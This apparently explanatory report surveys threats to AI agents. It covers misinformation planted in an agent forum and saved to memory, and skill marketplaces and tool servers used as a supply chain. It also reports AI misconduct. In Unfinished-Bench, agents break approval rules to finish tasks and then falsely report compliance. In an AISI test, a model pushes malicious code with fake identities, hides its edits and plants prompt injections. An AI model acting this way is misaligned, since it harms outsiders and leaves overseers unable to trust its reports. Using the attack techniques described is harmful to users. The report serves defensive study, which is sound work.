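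Any channel the agent monitors could carry the false claim. Zhang and colleagues chose a social network because a single post can reach many agents and owners are unlikely to read the feed themselves. They based it on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where most users are AI agents. Moltbook launched in late January 2026 and within weeks had more than 1.5 million registered agents by its own count. The researchers built a private replica, MissClaw, from Moltbook's open-source code to avoid misleading strangers' agents, and they gave each run a fresh forum.

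The attacker in these experiments can open several accounts and moderate a forum, but can't see or change the victim's files. The researchers wrote nine scenarios. In three, a post recommended a real software package in a version with a known security flaw. In another three, the post promoted the riskier of two fictional cryptocurrency services, and in the last three it cited academic papers that don't exist.

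Five OpenClaw agents read the posts. They all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and differed only in the persona described in SOUL.md: Bold, Cheerful, Curious, Wise or Skeptical. An agent counted as misled if it recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or treated a fake paper as genuine. Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

### Effects in the same session

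In the first study, the agent read a false post during a heartbeat and then received a related request in the same session. The researchers varied who had written the post (a moderator or an ordinary user) and whether the comments all agreed with it. Agreement among the comments mattered more than who had written the post. When at least one comment expressed doubt, the post misled far fewer agents, even if a moderator had written it. This favours attackers, who may struggle to become moderators but can easily open a few accounts and post agreeing comments.

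When a moderator wrote the post, all the comments agreed with it and the agent had no web search, the post misled the Bold agent in 61.1% of runs and the Skeptical agent in 16.7%. The paper's headline figure, "up to 61%", is the rate for the persona misled most often, and the average across all five personas is about 47%. Owners choose a persona for its manner and may not realise that a more agreeable assistant can also be easier to fool.

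Giving the agents an optional web search tool lowered the average only to about 44%. Some agents didn't use it, and others searched but still trusted the post. With search available, the Bold agent's rate on the financial questions rose from 67% to 92%. Judging by the percentages, each of those two figures appears to come from only 12 runs, so the rise amounts to three runs.

### What the agent saves

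The second study tested whether a false claim would carry over into a new session. After the heartbeat, the agent did unrelated work for the user. The user then either asked it to save what it had learned, using one of four wordings, or made no such request. The researchers then started a fresh session and asked a question on the post's subject without mentioning the forum. The third study repeated this with a more realistic feed of 20 posts, only one of them false, and new harmless posts kept arriving.

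The table gives averages across the three subjects, without web search. "Misled" means misled in the new session.

| The user's save request | One post: saved | One post: misled | Feed of 20: saved | Feed of 20: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint to jot down anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| A polite request to save the day's lessons | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
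| An instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| A request to review the session and update MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Without a save request, the agents saved none of the false claims and gave none of the bad advice in the new session. The first row therefore also serves as a control, suggesting that the errors in the other rows came from memory rather than gaps in Haiku 4.5's knowledge. The zero result might not hold in longer sessions, since some configurations also save memories automatically before compressing the conversation.

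The two most striking results, 91.1% saved and 75.6% misled, occurred only with the strongest request and a heartbeat that sent the agent straight to the false post. The user asked only for a record of the session and never mentioned the post. A user who wants to save their work may therefore also save a stranger's claim that the agent read during the session.

The realistic feed cut both rates by more than two-thirds for the strongest request. OpenClaw also trims old tool results from the context window, which may have removed some posts before the agent saved anything. The remaining 17.8% could still be worth an attacker's time, because writing one post takes almost no effort and every agent that follows the forum may read it. The saving rate dips in the fourth row because the samples are small, and the difference from the row above is only about two runs.

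Web search helped more here than in the first study. For the strongest request and a single post, it reduced the share of misled agents from 75.6% to 42.2%. The largest drop was in the financial questions, from 73.3% to 20.0%. This is surprising because the services were fictional, so no search could have confirmed which was safer. Perhaps the agents became cautious when they found no trace of either service.

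These figures come from one small Anthropic model, since succeeded by Haiku 5.5, and from the OpenClaw release of January 24, 2026. OpenClaw later began removing heartbeat turns that end in HEARTBEAT_OK from the session's transcript, so less background reading should now remain when the owner returns. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that change, but they argue that it leaves the underlying problem in place, since the heartbeat and the chat still share a context, and OpenClaw's newer "Proactive check" also uses the main conversation by default.

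### Whether misinformation counts as injection

The false posts aren't prompt injection if the term means placing instructions in content that an agent will read. Zhang and colleagues take this view, writing that "prompt injection is not required". The posts would count under broader definitions, such as Xie and colleagues' cross-session injection and Microsoft's memory poisoning, which both cover planted facts.

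The choice of definition affects which defences seem sufficient. Most defences against injection are meant to stop a model from following outsiders' instructions. Suppose a developer achieved this perfectly, with the strict separation of instructions and data that David C says language models lack. The model would never follow an instruction in a forum post, but it would still read the post as data, which is supposed to inform its answers. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they don't stop a database from storing a false address.

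A scanner that looks for commands would not flag a post that falsely calls a software version ready for production. To catch the lie, it would need evidence that the version has a security flaw or that one person controls all the accounts praising it. Public security advisories could supply evidence of the flaw, but there is no equivalent list for checking whether a supplier has really changed its bank account. The forum's operator might be able to detect that one person controls the accounts, but the agent sees only comments that agree.

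When a chatbot repeats a bad web page and links to it, the problem seems to be ordinary gullibility, like a person believing a false review, rather than a software vulnerability, because the user can check the source. This explanation is less convincing for a background agent, where the software's design adds to the problem by mixing background reading with the owner's conversation and saving claims without their source. Developers could change both of these design choices, whether or not they improve the model's judgment.

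### Breaking rules to finish a task

The attacks above all involve an outsider who intends harm. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in 97 scenarios with no attacker. The scenarios are set in seven invented organisations, including a retailer, a hospital system and a university, each with staff, internal documents and working tools. In each scenario, a well-meaning user gives the agent a task and leaves. The agent can finish only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to waive, such as a requirement for a second signature on a payment.

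The people who could give approval are away, and the agent cannot contact them. It can do part of the task and report back, or break the rule and complete the task. A program checks which happened by testing whether the agent changed something it should have left alone, such as the unsigned payment or records under a legal hold.

Lee and colleagues test persistence, by which they mean continued effort to finish a task, not persistent state. In the persistent condition, the agent has instructions to keep working until the task is done. If it stops early, the harness sends a message to put it back to work, up to six times. Each message is marked as automatic, so the agent shouldn't mistake it for the user insisting or giving permission.

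The researchers also varied where the rule appeared. Averaged over 12 openly available models, the agents broke the rule at these rates:

| Where the rule appears | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| An internal document that the task refers to | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| The user's own request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The position of the rule mattered more than persistence. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under persistence, the relevant section had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of the 98 sampled cases that a language model reviewed, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning but gave the user's goal more weight.

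In one run, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had one. Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google, first tried to sign under an authorised person's name, but the payment tool rejected this. It then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the harness sent it back to work twice, it noted that an exception procedure was only for payments returned by the bank, but used it anyway. When the user's request contained the same rule, the same model refused to make the payment despite all six reminders.

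Half of the violations that occurred only under persistence came before the harness had sent any reminders, so the reminders weren't the whole cause. At that point, the agent had only its initial instructions to finish the job. Many developers include similar instructions because agents otherwise tend to stop too soon.

An owner who wasn't watching would depend on the agent's final report. The reviewed sample contained 178 violations. The agent falsely reported that it had complied in 60 of them and disclosed the violation, with or without an excuse, in 67. In most of the others, it described what it had done without calling it a violation. One model published a status update without the required approval, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft.

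Under persistence, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Lee and colleagues tested no closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and used only one harness, Hermes. They also designed every task so that a rule conflicted with the goal, which presumably happens far less often in ordinary work. The rates therefore measure how often agents break rules when they face such a conflict, not the share of an owner's jobs that will go wrong.

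### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, describes a more serious case in its *Incident Report*. Agents in an evaluation had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

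In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to plant prompt injections for other people's coding agents. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

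One agent also left messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Agents in later runs found and used these. AISI had given each run its own isolated machine, but a public website served as shared storage between runs.

The test conditions made deception more likely, although nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. It hadn't told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid manipulating people. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within its limits. AISI says the error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

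Simon Willison was surprised mainly by the lack of network restrictions. Given that and the disabled classifiers, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". The behaviour began on July 25, but AISI's monitoring did not catch it until July 28, when it detected data leaving through the Tor anonymity network.

Anthropic first told Axios that the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In October, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, and it called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

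### Whether the model knew its target was real

During the worst run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were, the incident would look more like the result of a badly designed test than of a fault in the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

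The researchers summarised the transcript up to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code, using the same process that the original test used to condense long runs. They then added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and had the model continue from there with simulated tools. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When asked separately about the same situation, it mostly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task's limits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An explicit ban therefore worked much better than evidence that implied one.

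Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it treated a CLAUDE.md file in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although any human developer who uses Claude Code might have such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios with a similar temptation. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave in their written reasoning for not doing so.

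| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
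| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because it mostly reflects attacks that the model thought it couldn't carry out. A more capable model with the same attitude might succeed. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because these models suspected an alignment test (a test of whether they act as intended and respect their limits) much more often than Mythos 5 did, and may have behaved better as a result. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real.

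Biased reasoning of this kind can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed this, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic first called three of the four incidents closer to operational failures, but later withdrew that reading because it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

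Anthropic thinks the behaviour in those four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Unfinished-Bench gives some reason to doubt this, since its agents were doing office work when they broke rules they had read. But those agents were weaker models from other developers, and most of what they did was much less elaborate than inventing a group of people to pressure a stranger.

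### Adversary models and the agent's own conduct

A threat model that lists only outside adversaries omits these failures. The agents in Unfinished-Bench had no internet access and worked with their own organisation's documents, at the request of a legitimate user. Such an agent reads no untrusted content, so it passes both Willison's lethal trifecta test and Meta's Rule of Two, even if it can make payments. A scanner for injected instructions has nothing to detect. The agent is not a confused deputy either, because nobody without authority led it to misuse its own authority.

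Developers and testers often treat an agent's conduct separately from the threat of adversaries, though an owner could list the agent as an adversary too. AISI (2026) called alignment "an additional dimension" of its incident and investigated it alongside its work on sandboxing and monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a separate threat model for misalignment in high-stakes settings.

Harm caused by an attacker and harm from a model's own misconduct call for different tests and remedies. A security tester looks for the worst result a determined person can produce, because an attacker will use whatever input works. A tester studying a model's own conduct measures how often it misbehaves across ordinary tasks, and has to worry that the model will recognise the test. Anthropic found that adding more alignment environments to training reduced biased reasoning, but that wouldn't help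 an owner whose agent had mistaken a false bank account number for a real one.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the year's incidents as one problem. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. But he also sees a shared failure in that nobody was monitoring the agents.

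His second point limits how far the separation can go. A restriction on where an agent may send data works whether a stranger's email or the agent's own determination prompts the attempt. AISI's remedies were mostly of this kind. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs evaluations. An owner who finds an unexpected payment in the morning may not know at first which kind of failure caused it, but has to prevent another one in either case.

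The distinction also depends on whose system is at risk. AISI needed to include an agent that exceeds its task in its threat model. To the maintainer on GitHub, Mythos 5 was an ordinary outside attacker using several accounts to try to get malicious code into a public project. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached anyone who installed the project, including people whose agents install software for them.

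## Skills, plugins and tool servers as a supply chain

The owner of the morning-inbox agent chose to install the skill that formats its summaries, so the skill's author is in a better position than the fraudster. If the skill includes a script, the script can act without having to mislead the model. Even without a script, the harness presents the author's text as instructions for the job, not as an email to summarise.

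*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that malicious text in a skill defeats one family of injection defences. These defences rank text in the context window by its source and give outside content less authority, but they already rank a skill's text above outside content.

A program's supply chain is the people, packages and websites that contribute to it before it runs. An agent's supply chain also includes prose, because a sentence in a skill can have the same effect as a line of code. OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins, which closed in April 2024, exposed users to less supply-chain risk. A plugin's code ran on its provider's servers, a manifest fixed the operations it offered, and reviewers checked the plugin before publication.

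### From publication to execution

Suppose an author publishes the formatting skill on ClawHub. Its SKILL.md file opens with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in plain English, and a script lays out the summary. The author can put anything in either file. So can anyone who steals the author's login, who also gains the trust of the skill's existing users. The script may load packages from a public registry such as PyPI, so the maintainers of those packages can change what the script does. When a language model helps write a skill, it sometimes invents the name of a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can register that name and wait for the script to install it.

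An agent's owner finds a skill in a listing and judges it by its name, download count and ratings. An attacker can publish a skill under a similar name, or use automated accounts to download and praise it. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) notes that users often trust the marketplace and install skills without examining them. The agent later chooses among the installed skills by comparing each request with the descriptions their developers wrote, so a developer can word a description to get a skill chosen.

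Installing a skill copies its files from the registry to the owner's machine, so anyone who controls the registry can replace the files. An outsider may also be able to publish a skill with the same name as a company's private one, so that the installer fetches the outsider's version. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) includes this attack, known as dependency confusion, among six classes of attack.

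The owner then configures the skill by giving it access keys, service addresses and permissions. A malicious author can write a setup guide that asks for more access than the job needs, or supply a settings template that points to their own server. Claude Code had a related flaw, since fixed, that let an attacker use a project's settings file to send all of the agent's traffic, including login tokens, to an address they chose.

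When a session starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. If the model judges a skill relevant, it reads the rest of SKILL.md. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it, and only the script's output enters the context window, so the model normally acts on the result without having seen the code. Strangers can also interfere at this point by writing the emails or web pages that the skill processes.

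Bhardwaj adds a final phase in which the skill writes to lasting storage. A skill that adds a line to AGENTS.md can influence sessions in which the agent never uses it, and the line remains after the owner uninstalls the skill.

### The early-2026 ClawHub campaign

Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and disclosed a coordinated campaign, ClawHavoc, on February 1. By February 5, researchers at the security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Li, Wu and colleagues explain that this took the attackers little effort because ClawHub accepted skills from any account more than a week old and didn't verify publishers' identities. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings, and one malicious skill reached the top of its category.

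VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, reported in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that hundreds of malicious skills disguised as helpful automation delivered backdoors, remote-access tools and programs that steal passwords. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, the skills often looked clean but contained instructions for the agent to download and run a program from elsewhere. A scanner that searches the skill's folder for malicious code may find only what looks like a setup step.

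The stolen data included browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, access keys for language models and keys for logging in to other computers. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described five techniques found in skills, including changing what an agent does when it next wakes. In CarryoverBench, an attacker needed a persuasive email to plant a task for the agent's next wake-up. But a skill's author can write the same task into the skill's instructions or have a script add it to the agent's files.

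### Flaws left by honest authors

Attackers have long published packages on registries such as npm and PyPI with malware hidden in scripts that run during installation. This threat is weaker for skills, because harnesses such as Claude Code don't run a skill's install script automatically. Skills can also contain ordinary programming mistakes, which an attacker can exploit without publishing anything.

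Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for such mistakes in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Their threat model excludes malicious skill authors. The attacker controls only content that the agent processes, such as an email, and wants to run code or read credentials on the owner's machine. The researchers identify five exposure points, two carried over from software packages and three specific to agents.

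| Exposure point | Origin | Skills affected | Test of whether an attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A package with a known flaw | Carried over | 1,555 | 0 of 14 cases in a sandbox |
| A flaw in the skill's own code | Carried over | 315 | 21 of 22 cases in a sandbox |
| A risky install command in SKILL.md | Peculiar to agents | About 910 | Not tested |
| A credential printed in a script's output | Peculiar to agents | 22 confirmed, perhaps 125 more | 3 of 4 cases in a sandbox |
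| The agent's own command line | Peculiar to agents | Doesn't depend on the skill's code | 95 of 200 skills with a live agent |

The 1,555 skills in the first row are about half of those whose package versions the researchers could determine. In 78.3% of them, at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill. Six months later, skill authors had upgraded or removed the faulty package in only 1.7% of the cases the researchers could recheck.

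The danger is lower than these numbers imply, because attacker-controlled input could reach the faulty function in only 47 of the 1,555 skills. Many skills listed a package but never loaded it, or loaded it without calling the faulty function. Many of the flaws would only let an attacker crash a server, and these skills don't run one.

Flaws in a skill's own code were rarer but much easier to exploit. One skill sends excerpts from an e-book to a language model, asks it to write a function for finding the chapters, and runs the code it returns. An attacker who hides an instruction in the book can get malicious code into that function. The skill's author intended every step, so there is no faulty package for a scanner to report.

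### Instructions, output and the command line

The other three exposure points exist because a language model reads the skill's documentation, builds its commands and receives its output.

About 910 skills had a risky install command in SKILL.md, such as one that downloads a script and runs it immediately. Only about 40 had one in an install script. A security check that covers only install scripts would miss most of these commands, which enter the model's context whenever it uses the skill. Li, Guo and colleagues counted the commands but didn't measure how often an agent runs them.

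When a script run by an agent prints a password by mistake, the harness copies it into the model's context window, where any later injection can try to get the model to send it out. In ordinary software, the password would go to a screen or a log file. A malicious script can also include instructions in its output to influence the model's next step.

An attacker can run commands through text that an agent copies into its command line. Suppose a travel skill has the agent run a script with the name of a city, and an attacker sends an email with a command hidden in the destination field. The agent copies the field into its command line, and the shell, the program that interprets command lines, runs the hidden command before the skill's script starts.

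Li, Guo and colleagues tested this on 200 skills that their scanner had flagged, using GPT-4o mini as the agent. The attacker's command ran with 97 of them, and in 95 of those cases the agent had pasted it into its own command line in a form that the shell would run. Of the 97 skills, 56 had no exploitable code flaw. When the researchers repeated the 97 attacks with a tool that passes the city name to the script without a shell, only 10 still worked, all on skills with a confirmed flaw.

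The 48.5% success rate comes from testing one small 2024 model on skills that a scanner had already flagged. In a pilot on five skills, the larger GPT-4o refused values that were recognisably code, so current models would probably block more of these attacks. The division between shell and skill seems likely to outlast that figure, because any agent that pastes outside text into a command line has the same weakness.

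A malicious author can split an attack between a skill's instructions and its code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations, apparently from a public collection of test attacks. Its instructions require the agent to run a backup script after each edit, and the script uploads the presentation to a stranger's server. The instruction looks routine, and many honest scripts upload files, so a reviewer has to read both the instructions and the script to recognize the theft.

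### Tool descriptions that steer the model

Most injection tests assume that an agent's tool descriptions are truthful. In tool-description poisoning, the operator of a tool server puts instructions for the model in a tool's description.

An honest description might be "returns the weather for a city." A poisoned one might add an instruction to first read a certain settings file and include its contents in the request. The model has to rely on descriptions to some extent because it has no other guide to what a tool does. The poisoned tool can do harm without running, because its description could include an instruction to add an extra recipient whenever the model uses the owner's ordinary email tool. This would let the attacker use the email tool's authority.

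The Model Context Protocol doesn't prevent this. According to Bhardwaj, a server declares the format of its tools' inputs and outputs but not which files, networks or programs they will use. A harness can therefore check that a city name is text, but it has no list of what the tool may do to check the description against. Bhardwaj cites two studies of tool poisoning. MCPTox tests it on real MCP servers, and MCP-ITP automates it.

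Skill descriptions give attackers the same opening, because they enter the system prompt of every session whether or not the agent uses the skill. Li, Wu and colleagues observe that a reviewer who studies a skill's instructions but skims its description gives the more consequential part less scrutiny.

### The consent gap

Li, Wu and colleagues use the term consent gap for the difference between what an owner thinks they are approving and what a skill can do. Let *D* be the actions the skill declares, and *A* all the actions available to the agent. The owner reads about *D*, but the skill can direct the agent to do anything in *A*. The gap is *A* \ *D*, the actions in *A* that are not in *D*. For the formatting skill, *D* might be reading today's messages and producing text, while *A* might include sending mail, deleting files and adding scheduled jobs.

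In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack using a skill presented as a GIF maker. Its script downloaded and ran real ransomware, which encrypted the user's files while the agent received normal-looking output. The user had approved the skill, and that approval allowed the script to encrypt files as well as make images.

The approval also persists, so the inbox job can use the formatting skill every morning without new approval, even if someone has altered the skill's files. A skill's author can declare a narrower set of tools in an optional field, but the skill format doesn't require a harness to enforce it. Claude Code takes the field into account when it authorises tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it. An owner who relies on the declaration may therefore have less protection than they think.

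Li, Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the format itself, but the size of the gap depends on the harness. A sandbox makes *A* smaller, and an approval prompt before each shell command gives the owner another chance to refuse. For an unsandboxed OpenClaw agent with broad permissions, *A* is nearly everything the owner's user account can do.

### A formal attacker for skills

Bhardwaj tries to replace case-by-case scanning with mathematical guarantees. The work builds on the Dolev–Yao attacker, a standard model from the early 1980s for analysing security protocols. This attacker controls the network and can read, block, alter or send any message, but can't break the encryption. Bhardwaj's version, DY-Skill, replaces the network with the supply chain and the messages with skill packages. Each package has a name, a version, a payload and a list of declared capabilities.

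The attacker can perform six operations:

- intercept a package in transit and learn its contents
- inject a package into a registry
- modify a package in transit
- drop a package so that it never arrives
- forge a skill with any code, any declared capabilities and a misleading name
- compromise a registry and change its entries

The attacker remembers everything they have seen and can use it to build new packages, but they can't forge a digital signature without the signer's key. The model also assumes that a skill running in a correctly built sandbox can't reach any resource it doesn't have permission to use.

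Under this assumption, Bhardwaj proves that DY-Skill is maximal, meaning it can reproduce the effects of any other attacker the model can describe. A defence that holds against DY-Skill therefore holds against all of them. The moves in the proof all involve handling packages, so someone who edits a web page that an honest skill later reads falls outside the model.

Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, examines a skill before installation. It estimates the skill's access to eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the shell, on a scale from none through read and write to admin. It then checks that, for every resource *r*:

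inferred access to *r* ≤ declared access to *r*

If this holds, then by the theorem the skill's actual access never exceeds what it declared. Suppose the formatting skill declares that it only reads files, but its script contains a command that sends data to a website. The tool infers write access to the network, compares it with the declared level of none, and reports a violation.

The guarantee covers only the operations that the tool finds in the skill, and the tool may miss a command that a script assembles while running. The guarantee also covers only whether the skill's access is declared accurately, not whether that access is meant for harm. If the presentation skill declared that it reads files and sends data over the network, the theft would fall within its declared limits. The runtime sandbox, which would stop a skill from exceeding those limits, is a design for future work.

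Bhardwaj states that the guarantees don't cover harm that works through prose, as when a harmless-looking skill's description manipulates the model into unintended actions. The analysis can detect a command or web address in the instructions, but it can't determine what a model will do after reading an ordinary English sentence.

SkillFortify also searches for known suspicious patterns, which catches some malicious prose. In a test on 270 malicious and 270 benign artificial skills, it detected 250 of the malicious ones, including 21 of 24 prompt injections, and raised no false alarms. It missed all eight cases of dependency confusion, because a skill's own files don't show that its name clashes with another. Bhardwaj drew the patterns and the test attacks partly from the same incidents, so the detection rate may not hold for new attacks.

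### Skills that agents write for themselves

An agent can also write its own skills, for example to save a procedure that worked. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) lists the "self-generated-skill attacker" as one of three kinds of adversary. This is the agent itself when a model error or hostile input leads it to write, register and use a new skill. Metere accepts that this is not an attacker in the usual sense but argues that the operator faces the same problem.

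Suppose the fraudster's email describes the "correct" way to process supplier invoices, and the agent saves it as a skill. There is no publisher account to trace, no registry scans the file, and the owner may never see an installation request. The consent gap is widest here because the owner hasn't consented to anything. A self-written skill can also do more damage than a false note in memory, since later sessions treat it as a procedure to follow and it may include a script.

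Metere proposes a rule that agents can't change a loaded skill during a session without approval. An approved change produces a new skill, which must be checked before the next session can use it. An agent that worked out a better procedure overnight would therefore have to wait for the check before using it. Metere works for Enclawed, whose agent framework follows this approach. Metere supports the rule mainly by argument, so it remains unclear how often agents write harmful skills in practice.

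### How common malicious skills are

Published estimates of the share of malicious skills range from 0.16% to about 12%. One of the most careful comes from Zhao and colleagues, who collected 66,157 skills from ClawHub on April 20, 2026. Their scanner, which analyses instructions and code together, flagged 2,473. The researchers ran each flagged skill in isolation with fake credentials, recorded its behaviour, and reviewed the evidence by hand. They confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.9% of all the skills collected.

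Only about a quarter of the flagged skills were malicious, although 80% of the scanner's alarms had been correct in an earlier test. Half of the skills in that test were malicious, whereas nearly all the skills on ClawHub are harmless. Even if a scanner wrongly flags fewer than 3% of the harmless skills there, its false alarms will outnumber its correct ones. A study that reports raw scanner results can therefore overstate the share of malicious skills, giving a figure several times higher than a study that checks each case.

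VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) uses a different kind of sample, 35,878 skills submitted to the company's service. People may submit files because they already suspect them, and ClawHub began using VirusTotal to screen its skills after the February reports. The share of malicious skills among these submissions could therefore be well above or below the share on ClawHub. VirusTotal has also defined "malicious" fairly broadly. When it analysed 3,016 OpenClaw skills in February, Socket reports, the "malicious characteristics" it counted included staged downloads and instructions meant to coerce unsafe behaviour. A skill could have these characteristics without containing any malware.

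Snyk, which sells security tools, examined 3,984 skills for *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* and reported three very different percentages, depending on the definition used. The table compares these with other counts, including one from a scan, cited by Bhardwaj, of several agent platforms.

| Counted by | Sample | What counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 skills on ClawHub, around February 1 | Malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
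| Snyk | 3,984 skills from major marketplaces, early 2026 | Confirmed malicious payload | 76 | 1.9% |
| Snyk | The same | At least one critical security issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| Snyk | The same | Any security issue | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| Multi-platform scan | 98,380 skills, study from February | Confirmed malicious | 157 | 0.16% |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | 48,682 skills on ClawHub, March | Exploitable flaw in an honest author's code | 315 | 0.6% |
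| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 skills on ClawHub, April | Confirmed malicious | 627 | 0.9% |

Much of the remaining difference comes from a few prolific attackers. ClawHavoc accounted for 335 of Koi's 341 malicious skills, and without them the malicious share in Koi's data falls to about 0.2%. Two publishers accounted for 88% of the skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as malicious, and without those two the share falls to about 0.1%. Both figures are close to the 0.16% from the multi-platform scan. The 0.2% figure rests on only six skills, but the pattern suggests a low background level of malicious skills with occasional large campaigns. If so, a study's percentage depends heavily on whether it samples the registry before the registry removes a campaign's skills.

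The date matters for the same reason. By July 15, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills were still identifiable in ClawHub's records, all with a warning label. Unit 42 looked specifically for skills that had got past ClawHub's new screening between February and May, and reported five. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a report by the security company Acronis. Acronis's count is lower than Antiy's total of 1,184 from nine months earlier, but the two companies may have counted different things over different periods, so the difference doesn't show a decline.

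Some skills are far more popular than others, so these percentages don't measure an owner's chance of installing a malicious one. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that a single family of malicious skills reached 1.7 million downloads by August 2026, yet that family would barely affect a count of skills. The download figure may overstate the number of victims, because attackers inflate download counts to make their skills look trustworthy.

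## Third-party content that changes after review

An owner who reads every line of a skill before installing it learns only what the skill contained that day. Many skills also rely on material stored elsewhere, such as a web page or a software package. Whoever controls that material can change it later without touching the files the owner read.

### Time of check and time of use

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a privileged program checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. If the user replaces the file with a link to a protected one between those two steps, the program writes to the protected file, even though it checked only the original.

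That gap usually lasts a fraction of a second, so the attacker has to win a race. The gap between reviewing a skill and using it can last for months, and the attacker chooses when to make the change. A review still applies only if, for everything the agent uses:

content at the time of use = content at the time of the check

Suppose the author of the inbox agent's formatting skill keeps a style guide on a website, and the skill's instructions have the agent read it before writing each summary. The owner reads the skill and the guide on Monday and approves both. On Thursday evening, the author adds a line to the guide telling the agent to include a certain link in every summary. At seven on Friday, the timer starts the agent, which reads the new version. The skill's files on the owner's machine haven't changed, so checking them again wouldn't reveal the new line.

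A skill can also update itself, or the harness can update it automatically. A script can install the newest version of a package each time it runs. The operator of a tool server can change its replies at any time. Red Hat (2026) points out that this requires no change to the plugin's code, so it triggers no review or automated tests.

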